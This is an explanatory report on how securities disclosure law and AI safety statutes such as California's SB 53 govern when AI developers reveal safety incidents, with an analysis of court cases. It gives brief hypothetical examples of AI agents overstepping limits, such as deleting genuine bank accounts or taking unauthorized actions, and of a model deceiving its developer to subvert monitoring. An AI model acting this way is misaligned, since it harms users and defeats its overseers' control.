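# How securities disclosure obligations shape when and how AI firms reveal safety incidents

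## AI safety incidents and who must be told about them

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside its intended limits in a way that could cause harm. For example, a bank asks an AI agent to remove duplicate entries from its customer database, and the agent deletes several thousand genuine accounts, locking their owners out of their money for a week. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not. The same case would be a near miss if an engineer happened to see the agent's command and cancelled it in time. Near misses help safety engineers find faults before anyone is harmed, but they are easy to keep quiet because nobody outside the company has noticed anything.

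The company that built or runs an AI system usually learns of an incident first. Whether anyone else learns of it depends partly on safety law and securities law. Safety law requires some AI developers to report certain incidents to a government agency so that officials can respond. Securities law, which governs the sale of shares and bonds, requires companies that sell shares to the public to give investors certain information about the business. An incident may fall under both, one or neither. For example, a developer may have to report to the State of California that a model deceived the staff who monitor it, even if the incident doesn't reduce sales. A fault that drives away a developer's largest customer may matter a great deal to shareholders but not be covered by any AI safety statute.

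Until 2026, securities law had little effect on the specialist AI laboratories because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies. Two of the three are now on the stock market, and the third plans to join them.

### Reports to safety regulators

The main American statute already in force is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold applies regardless of what the model can do. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and has extra duties.

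The trigger, the condition that makes a report compulsory, is a "critical safety incident". It takes four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes to pass and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
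- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

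Most near misses fall outside this definition, because only the clause on deception applies without actual harm. The theft of a model's weights creates no duty to report if nobody is hurt, and neither does the agent's deletion of the bank's accounts, unless the damage passes $1 billion.

The act gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it, but doesn't define "discovering". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also report incidents through the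 same confidential portal, which Cal OES describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Investors will see very little of these incident reports, which are exempt from California's Public Records Act on the ground that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Officials may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, state agencies or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report containing only anonymized and aggregated information. A shareholder could learn from it how many incidents developers had reported, but not which companies had reported them.

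Only California's Attorney General can sue over an unreported incident, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face the penalty. The same penalty applies to large developers that make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This rule resembles the one against misleading statements in securities law, but it has a different enforcer and is meant to protect a different group of people. Under the act, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so an incident that did no harm beyond reducing a developer's market value, by however much, would not be a critical safety incident.

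Employees can also reveal incidents. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on safety risks for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. Executives who withhold an incident therefore risk having the employees who investigated it report it.

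Companies have built procedures around these rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. The framework covers how the company responds to safety incidents. Anthropic also has a separate voluntary policy for what it considers best practice beyond the law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's and give the New York Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law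 firm Davis Polk.

New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Accounts from December 2025, before the final text, differ on when the 72 hours begin. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the duty to report arises when a company knows of an incident or reasonably believes that one has occurred. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described 72 hours from the company's determination that an incident has occurred. This difference can move the due date by more than 72 hours. If engineers have good grounds to suspect an incident on March 3 and confirm it on March 24, the report is due on March 6 under the reasonable-belief standard but March 27 under the determination standard, and the company controls how fast the investigation goes. In California, if discovery means confirmation, the same company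 would have until April 8.

The European Union's AI Act imposes two duties to report "serious incidents", broadly those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55(1)(c) covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to the law firm Freshfields. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, who report to a national market surveillance authority, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The systemic-risk duty applies to frontier developers as such. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

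A voluntary Code of Practice lets these developers show that they comply. Its reporting deadlines depend on severity. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Other incidents have longer deadlines, up to 15 days, according to *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology. The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reporting must cover the chain of events, the model's part in them and an analysis of the root cause, which is far more than the short statement California requires.

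Two passages in the code could affect a company's willingness to report. Signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the AI Office must keep their reports confidential. Both passages appear in the version on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The code also commits developers to gathering records before anything goes wrong, because evidence is often scattered and staff may lose or overwrite it before they realize an incident has happened.

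The EU has delayed some of its AI rules, though not those for frontier models. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026 according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), postpones the main obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably applies to little before December 2027 because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

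| Rule | Trigger | Reporting clock | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymized annual report from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident, largely on California's model | 72 hours | New York State; the Department of Financial Services enforces | Developers publish risk-management documents; incident reports go to the state |
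| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (in force) | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code of Practice | AI Office | Confidential |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (main duties from December 2, 2027) | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days by severity, from awareness of the incident and its likely link to the system | National market surveillance authority | Confidential |

Congress could still override the two state laws. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also preempt state AI laws, place a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither had become law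 by early December 2026. Even without preemption, SB 53 lets California designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own and treat developers who follow that rule as compliant.

### Reports to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that oversees American securities markets. Its disclosure rules exist to give investors adequate information when they buy and sell shares. It does not judge whether a company's products are safe. Almost all the documents that companies file with it are public, and four types of filing matter most for AI incidents.

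A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, files a registration statement on Form S-1. The statement contains the prospectus, the document on which investors are supposed to base their decision. The prospectus includes a section of risk factors, which describes what could make the investment lose value. For an AI developer, these may include harm caused by a model. The company can first submit a draft registration statement confidentially, so that SEC staff can review it before the public reads it.

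After listing, the company files reports on a schedule. The annual report on Form 10-K contains audited accounts, a description of the business and updated risk factors. A shorter report on Form 10-Q follows each of the first three quarters. Between these reports, the company must disclose specified events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. An incident in early January that does not require an 8-K might therefore first appear in a filing in late April or May. Whether it appears at all depends largely on whether it is material, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision.

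A private company files none of these periodic reports. It must not defraud the people who buy its shares, but they are mostly venture funds, large companies and employees, who learn about the business largely through private negotiation. It tells the public about safety only when AI law requires it or when it chooses to. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each new family of models, describing known limitations and the results of safety tests, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

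Once an AI company is listed, the safety reports it writes for researchers also reach investors, who may compare them with the risk factors in its latest 10-K. Shareholders can sue if they bought at a price inflated by false or misleading statements. Listing does not change the company's safety duties. SB 53's obligations are cumulative with those under other laws, so when a company must report an incident to California and also disclose it to investors, neither a confidential report to the state nor an 8-K satisfies both duties.

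### Which AI developers are listed

Alphabet (the parent of Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta were listed long before they built frontier models. AI is one of several businesses at each company, so an incident has to be very large to show in the group accounts. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company that owns xAI, went public in June 2026.

Anthropic is the first specialist AI laboratory to list in its own right. It filed confidentially around the start of June, at a valuation of $965 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*), and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised roughly $81 billion, the largest IPO on record (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The audience for its disclosures includes small investors, for whom it set aside up to 20%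 of the offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Because the prospectus included figures for the first nine months of 2026, the first periodic report will probably be a 10-K in early 2027.

OpenAI remains private. It announced on June 8, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1, and it made the announcement because it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*). By September the plan had slipped. Chief executive Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" in an interview (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported the delay alongside growing worry about AI safety. In early November the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that it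 expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). For now, two direct competitors with similar products and the same duties under SB 53 have different duties to investors.

The sums at stake under the two bodies of law differ greatly. California can recover at most $1 million for one unreported incident. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, took in that much about every sixteen minutes. A 1% fall in the share price of a company worth $965 billion costs its shareholders nearly $10 billion. Sums this large could encourage disclosure, because analysts and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) have a strong incentive to look for hidden incidents, and a company that conceals one may face a costly lawsuit when it is discovered. They could also distort when and how incidents are disclosed, if executives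 wait for a better week, choose softer words, or investigate slowly to avoid reaching the point at which a report is due.

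## When securities law requires a company to disclose an incident

An American company that does not tell investors about an incident breaks securities law only if the incident is material and a rule requires the company to disclose it. Courts treat these as separate requirements, so a company may lawfully stay silent for weeks about an incident that would halve its share price if no rule yet requires disclosure. It may also describe an immaterial incident inaccurately without committing securities fraud.

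### Which incidents are material

The modern test of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending that they sell TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued over facts that the statement left out, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. The appeals court had considered a fact material if a reasonable shareholder "might" find it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. In other words, the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

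The total mix includes what investors already know. TSC's shareholders had read that National owned 34% of the company and had named five of its ten directors, so the Court would not say it was obviously important that National's president also chaired TSC's board. An AI company could similarly argue that an incident it described in a system card in March adds little to a prospectus in November. It could not argue this about an incident that only the company and California's Office of Emergency Services know about.

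In *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court extended the test from *TSC*, a case about shareholder voting, to buying and selling shares, and addressed events that may never happen. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it had been in contact with Combustion Engineering, which later offered to buy it. Investors who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the parties agree on price and structure. The Court accepted that this rule would be easier to follow, but rejected it because it would exclude information that investors care about. Materiality instead depends on weighing the probability of the event against its magnitude for the company. A takeover ends a small company's independent existence, so early talks may be material even though most such talks fail.

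Many AI incidents are uncertain in the same way. When engineers find that an agent got around a restriction, the incident may not have caused any damage yet. Shareholders care about the chance that it will lead to lawsuits, lost customers, new regulation or a worse failure of the same kind.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and an incident has a 2% chance of costing it $50 billion in damages, fines, repairs and lost sales. The expected loss is 0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. Share prices often move by more than that in an hour. Now suppose the incident also has a 2% chance of costing people outside the company $2 trillion. Their expected loss is $40 billion, forty times the company's. An investor valuing the shares counts that harm only to the extent that it costs the company money, and the $50 billion already includes those costs.

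Stronger liability law would make the company bear more of the harm, but not all of it. If courts ordered the company to pay the full $2 trillion, it would go bankrupt, and its shareholders would lose only the $1 trillion their shares were worth. Their expected loss would be $20 billion, half the expected loss to outsiders.

Whether an incident is material also depends on the size of the company. For a developer worth $60 billion, a 2% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of about 1.7% of its value, and the full loss could ruin it. That developer would have more reason to treat the incident as material than the trillion-dollar company would, although the danger to the public is the same.

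The Supreme Court in *Basic* did not require anyone to multiply probability by magnitude, and it set no percentage at which a fact becomes material. Accountants had long used one, treating an error of less than 5% in a financial statement as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected this as a complete test. In its example of a company that has overstated its net income by 4%, managers may use the 5% figure for a preliminary view but must then consider the circumstances. A smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, conceals an unlawful transaction, affects compliance with regulation, or concerns a part of the business that management has presented as important.

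The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and is not binding. It also covers only errors in financial statements and leaves open whether an event could matter to investors for non-financial reasons. Still, it starts from the same "total mix" test that courts apply to every kind of fact, so its list is a reasonable guide to how courts might think about an incident with a small direct cost. According to Thomson Reuters (2024), experts at a 2024 meeting of the SEC's investor advisory committee thought the bulletin had held up well. They included Lynn Turner, the former SEC chief accountant behind it.

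These qualitative factors could change the result for the trillion-dollar company. Suppose that $400 billion of its value comes from hospitals, banks and governments that chose its models for their safety record. If investors who heard of the incident expected 5% of that business to leave, the shares would lose $20 billion, twenty times the direct expected loss. A competitor that sells chatbots for entertainment might lose almost nothing from the same failure. A company that markets itself as safe therefore has more incidents to disclose than one that doesn't, even if its systems are safer.

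The closest precedent for a safety incident is the Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Matrixx sold Zicam Cold Remedy, a nasal spray and gel containing zinc. The investors who sued alleged that it brought in about 70% of the company's sales. In 1999 a neurologist told Matrixx that a cluster of his patients had lost their sense of smell. In 2002 a researcher at the University of Colorado sent the company summaries of earlier studies of zinc's toxicity. By September 2003 one of her colleagues had seen ten patients with the same loss of smell and planned to present the cases at a medical meeting. Matrixx warned him that he did not have permission to use the company's name or its product names, and he removed Zicam's name from his poster.

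Over the following months Matrixx forecast that revenue would rise by more than 50%, then raised the forecast to 80%. After a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into complaints, the company called the link "completely unfounded and misleading". Its shares were at $13.55 before that report and fell to $9.94 a week later, when a national television program covered the doctors' findings.

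Matrixx argued that reports of side effects cannot be material until there are enough of them to show a statistically significant risk. The Court unanimously disagreed. Doctors and the FDA often act on weaker evidence, so a reasonable investor might as well. Rare effects may never produce enough data for a significance test, and it may be unethical to run a trial to confirm a suspected harm. But the Court did not treat every report as material. The FDA logged nearly 500,000 adverse event reports in 2009, and a user falling ill after taking a drug does little to show that the drug was the cause. Materiality also depends on the "source, content, and context" of the reports. For Zicam, the Court relied on reports from medical specialists, a plausible biological mechanism, and the product's share of sales.

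By the same reasoning, one user's complaint that a model gave dangerous medical advice would seldom be material. A dozen complaints from physicians about a company's main model, backed by internal tests that explain the failure, could well be material. The company could not justify not disclosing them by showing that the failure rate in its evaluations was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

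### Silence and half-truths

A company does not have to announce an incident immediately, even if the incident is material. The Supreme Court noted in *Matrixx* that companies can control what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". Matrixx faced liability because it had promised growth and vouched for Zicam's safety. If it had said nothing about either, the case against it would have been much weaker.

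Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general antifraud rule. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's statements from being misleading. The investor must also show scienter, an intent to deceive, though lower courts generally accept some forms of recklessness. Finally, the investor must show reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. Since *Basic*, courts have presumed that anyone who trades in a well-developed market relies on the share price, and that the price reflects the company's public statements. Thousands of investors can therefore sue together without each proving that they read a particular filing.

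In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court decided when a company's silence violates Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulfur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%. An investor argued that SEC rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat, and that breaking those rules was enough for a fraud claim.

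The Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission", in which a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if the company had a duty to speak. A half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads by leaving something out, does violate it. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert. For an AI developer, keeping quiet about an agent that deleted a customer's files would be a pure omission. Telling investors that outside testers found no dangerous behavior in a new model, while leaving out that the company's own staff found some a week later, would be a half-truth.

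Donald Langevoort, a securities law scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the Court drew this line in the wrong place. In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* (2025), he points out that Macquarie did file the section in which companies must describe the threats they know about. A reader who finds two threats there will assume there isn't a third, much as a land buyer told of two planned roads will assume no other road is coming. On this view, the section as a whole was a misleading statement. The Court left room for this argument by declining to decide what makes a statement a half-truth. But Langevoort expects defendants to argue that an omitted fact creates a half-truth only if it concerns the same subject as something the company said.

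The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out required information. The Court relied on this power when it rejected the claim that its ruling would give companies broad immunity. Langevoort replies that the agency's heavier penalties mostly depend on proving fraud, so the ruling weakens public enforcement as well as private suits.

Langevoort's account of how companies handle undisclosed problems would fit an AI incident well. In his example, a manufacturer's largest customers have cut their orders because of quality problems. Its managers want to wait because the problem may go away, their own jobs are at risk, and an announcement could drive off more customers. The chief executive will soon speak at an investor conference and plans to talk only about a new product line and the company's careful cash management. The company's disclosure staff may disagree about this, but Langevoort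 thinks they will start by assuming that silence is legitimate.

While a material incident remains undisclosed, executives who know of it may not sell their shares, and the company may not sell new ones to investors who are unaware of it. The limit on new sales is a problem for AI developers, which need to raise money often. Nasdaq's listing rules also require companies to publish material information promptly, except in unusual circumstances, but the exchange enforces these rules and courts have generally not let investors sue over them. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a company that privately briefs a large shareholder on an incident must usually tell the public too. A confidential report to a state safety agency does not trigger that duty.

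### The rules that call for disclosure

Most duties to disclose come from lists of what a filing must contain. Form 8-K has an item for material cybersecurity incidents, Item 1.05, but none for AI safety incidents as such. Regulation S-K contains the requirements for registration statements, annual reports and quarterly reports, and three of its items could cover an AI incident.

Item 103 requires a company to describe material pending legal proceedings, including any that it knows a government authority is contemplating. The company may leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10% of its current assets. The threshold is much lower for environmental cases brought by a government. A company must generally disclose these if it expects penalties of $300,000 or more, though it may choose a higher figure within limits. The SEC has therefore set a fixed and fairly low trigger for one kind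 of harm to outsiders, but it has no equivalent for AI safety. A $1 million penalty under California's SB 53 would be far too small to matter to a large developer's accounts.

Item 105 requires a company to disclose its material risk factors, but not to estimate how likely each one is. Item 303 requires management to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC treats "reasonably likely" as a lower threshold than "more likely than not", but a remote possibility does not meet it. A 2% chance of a $50 billion loss might therefore belong in the risk factors but not in the Item 303 discussion. If large customers had already begun to cancel because of the incident, it would probably belong in both.

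These items apply only when the next report is due, which may be up to three months away. In September 2025 President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, supported the idea. That change would roughly double the longest wait to disclose an incident that no other rule covers. In January 2026 Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, aiming to cut requirements that produce immaterial information. A narrower Item 105 or 303 would require companies to mention incidents in fewer cases.

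### Stricter liability for a registration statement

A company has much less freedom to stay silent when it first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or a half-truth, or omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". In explaining its decision in *Macquarie*, the Supreme Court cited this last phrase as evidence that Congress knew how to punish pure omissions, and had done so in Section 11 but not in the statute behind Rule 10b-5.

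The same omission can therefore have different legal consequences in a prospectus and an annual report. If Item 303 requires a developer to discuss an incident and its prospectus doesn't mention it, people who bought shares in the offering can sue under Section 11 without proving that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. If the developer leaves the incident out of its next annual report, investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission made something else in the report misleading.

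Damages under Section 11 start from the price the investor paid, up to the offering price, minus the shares' value when the suit began or, if the investor had already sold them, the sale price. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, about 980 million shares at $83, a fall to $73 would allow claims of up to $9.8 billion. The company could reduce that sum by proving that part of the fall had other causes. Courts judge the registration statement as of the day it took effect, so a later incident creates no liability under Section 11. A company therefore has a strong reason to investigate and disclose known problems before its offering, but investors have less protection once the offering is over.

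A statement of opinion can also be a half-truth. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it over some of them. As Langevoort recounts, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis, such as serious doubts among its own lawyers. The Court sent the case back for a closer look at what Omnicare knew. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" runs a similar risk if its own safety team has concluded that they are not.

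Predictions are also riskier in a first offering. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor that protects companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It applies if the company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings. A company new to the market has no history of public forecasts for investors to check, and it knows far more about itself than they do. A prediction that new safeguards will prevent a repeat of an incident therefore has no statutory protection in a first prospectus, though the same prediction might be protected in the next year's annual report. Courts can still find that specific warnings kept an over-optimistic prospectus from being misleading. Neither the safe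 harbor nor those warnings would excuse a false account of a past incident.

### Risks described as hypothetical after they have happened

Companies usually describe risk factors as things that could happen, such as an attack or a model behaving in unexpected ways. This wording can mislead if the event has already happened. For example, Matrixx warned in a quarterly report that product liability claims could harm its business, but did not mention that two Zicam users had already sued.

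The Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) treats the problem most fully. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had let outside developers see private profile data since 2015. The flaw exposed the data of nearly half a million users, according to The D&O Diary (2021), a blog on the liability of company directors. Google also found other weaknesses and could not work out how much data had been exposed in total. Its legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosure would bring regulatory scrutiny and testimony before Congress. Senior executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, reviewed the memo, and the company decided to say nothing and to close the consumer version of Google+, according to a summary of the case by Midpage, a legal research service.

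In quarterly reports filed in April and July 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In the preceding annual report, it had warned that security failures could damage its reputation and business. On October 8, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw and the decision to keep it quiet. The State of Rhode Island led a shareholder lawsuit, which a district court dismissed.

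The appeals court revived much of the case. It held that the two quarterly reports could have misled investors by omitting the flaw, because a warning about what might happen implies that it hasn't happened yet. Quarterly reports need only update the risk factors, but in this case even a seemingly routine sentence reporting no material changes could be the basis for a half-truth claim. This makes pure silence harder to maintain in practice than *Macquarie* suggests, since a listed company repeats or updates its risk factors every quarter.

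Alphabet objected that it had already repaired the flaw when it filed the reports, and that the reports made no claims about its security. The court was not persuaded that the repair ended the matter, because Google's business depends on users trusting it with their data, and three years of exposure could still affect its prospects. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, notes that the court also found sufficient allegations of scienter. The internal memo was central to this finding because it suggested that executives understood the consequences of disclosure. According to Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm, the court also reinstated claims under other parts of Rule 10b-5 that Alphabet had engaged in a scheme to defraud. It did not revive claims based on assurances about privacy and security that it considered too general for investors to rely on. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350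 million.

This suggests that an AI developer should update its risk factors when an incident occurs, even if engineers have already fixed the cause. But it also gives executives a reason not to ask for a frank internal memo on how the public would react, because that memo may later become the investors' best evidence.

The same court went further in a case against Facebook. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users without their proper consent. In its annual report of February 2017, Facebook warned that improper access to user data could harm its business and reputation. Investors argued that Facebook already knew about such access. In 2023 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one that their claim could proceed, although it was unclear how much harm Facebook could have foreseen when it filed the report.

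Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, thought the warning was about future harm to Facebook's business, and that no reasonable investor would take it as a promise that there had been no breaches. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had taken a similar view in 2015, when it ruled that Yum! Brands, which owns KFC, had not misled investors with conditional warnings about food safety while suppliers to its Chinese restaurants were failing tests. The court saw risk factors as describing what may go wrong, not what already has. Langevoort sides with the Facebook investors. He would treat the warning as a half-truth, and suspects that by February 2017 the risk factors were no longer enough and the matter needed a full discussion under Item 303.

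The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal on whether a company must mention a past event that poses no known threat of further harm to the business. It heard argument in November 2024, then dismissed the case without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands and binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters.

A developer there would be unwise to write that its models "may" take unauthorized actions if it knows that they already have. The easiest fix is to write that they "have in the past and may in the future" do so, which is accurate but leaves out how often it has happened and how serious it was. Langevoort argues that the law also requires the company to disclose the facts that show the risk has become real. Courts decide this case by case, and a company that discloses little may not learn for years whether it disclosed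 enough.

### The European rule

The European Union, by contrast, requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it as soon as possible, under Article 17 of its Market Abuse Regulation. Inside information is precise, non-public information that would be likely to affect the share price significantly if it became public. The duty applies between scheduled reports, even if the company has said nothing on the subject. It covers companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities on an EU market, so a Nasdaq listing alone does not bring a developer under it.

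European law also treats unlikely events differently. In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), a case about the early departure of Daimler's chief executive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a future event counts as precise information only if it has a realistic prospect of occurring. A very large potential effect on the share price does not lower that bar, though it can under *Basic*. A 2% chance of a $50 billion loss would probably fail this test. But the incident that created the risk has already happened, so the company would still have to ask whether news of the incident would move the price.

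A company may delay publication on its own responsibility if immediate disclosure would probably harm its legitimate interests and it can keep the information confidential. It must tell its regulator about the delay afterwards, and it must publish at once if the information leaks. A developer might delay disclosure to repair a vulnerability before attackers learn of it. Wanting to protect the share price would not normally justify a delay.

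Amendments that took effect on June 5, 2026 relaxed part of this regime. Companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a drawn-out process, such as merger negotiations, only the final event. This change probably does little to postpone news of an AI incident, which is a single event rather than a stage in a plan. The amendments also replaced the general condition that a delay must not mislead the public with a requirement that the delayed information not contradict the company's latest public communication on the same matter. A company that has just told investors that its agents stayed within their limits therefore cannot delay disclosing that one of them exceeded those limits.

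## What a company may say while it is going public

Antifraud rules punish a company for misleading investors. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must also obey rules that restrict its public statements, even true ones, during a "quiet period" around the offering. An AI developer that discovers a safety incident during this period has to work out whether it may publish a report.

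### Why the law restricts offers

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer its shares to the public before it files a registration statement, and restricts written offers after that. Congress wanted investors to rely on the prospectus, whose contents are prescribed by law and which carries strict liability. Lawyers call a breach of these restrictions gun-jumping. The restrictions apply even if the information is accurate, as the SEC (2005) noted in the release that introduced most of today's exceptions.

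The SEC and the courts treat any communication meant to stimulate market interest in a company or its planned offering as an "offer", not just a proposal to sell at a stated price, according to the law firm Pillsbury's guide *SEC Adopts Rule 163B Permitting All Issuers to Test the Waters*. A chief executive's magazine interview can therefore count. A bare account of a failure probably doesn't, because it is unlikely to make anyone want the shares. But incident reports usually also explain how the company caught the problem and what it has done to prevent a repeat, and investors could read that part as an advertisement for the company's safeguards.

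A company that breaks Section 5 may have to buy back shares at the price investors paid if those investors sue within a year. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares its underwriters opted to buy (Anthropic, 2026), so in theory its exposure would be about $93.5 billion. Buyers would want their money back only if the shares had fallen below $83, but a company's lawyers have to consider that possibility before they approve a blog post.

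### The stages of an offering

Before the public filing, Section 5 prohibits all offers, spoken or written. The statute doesn't define when this stage begins. Submitting a confidential draft to the SEC doesn't end it, because submitting a draft doesn't count as filing it.

After the filing, the company may make spoken offers, and its executives hold a road show, a series of presentations to investors. Written offers, which include emails, web pages and broadcasts, must be in a prospectus that meets the statute's requirements, unless an exception applies. This stage lasts until the SEC declares the registration statement effective and sales can go through.

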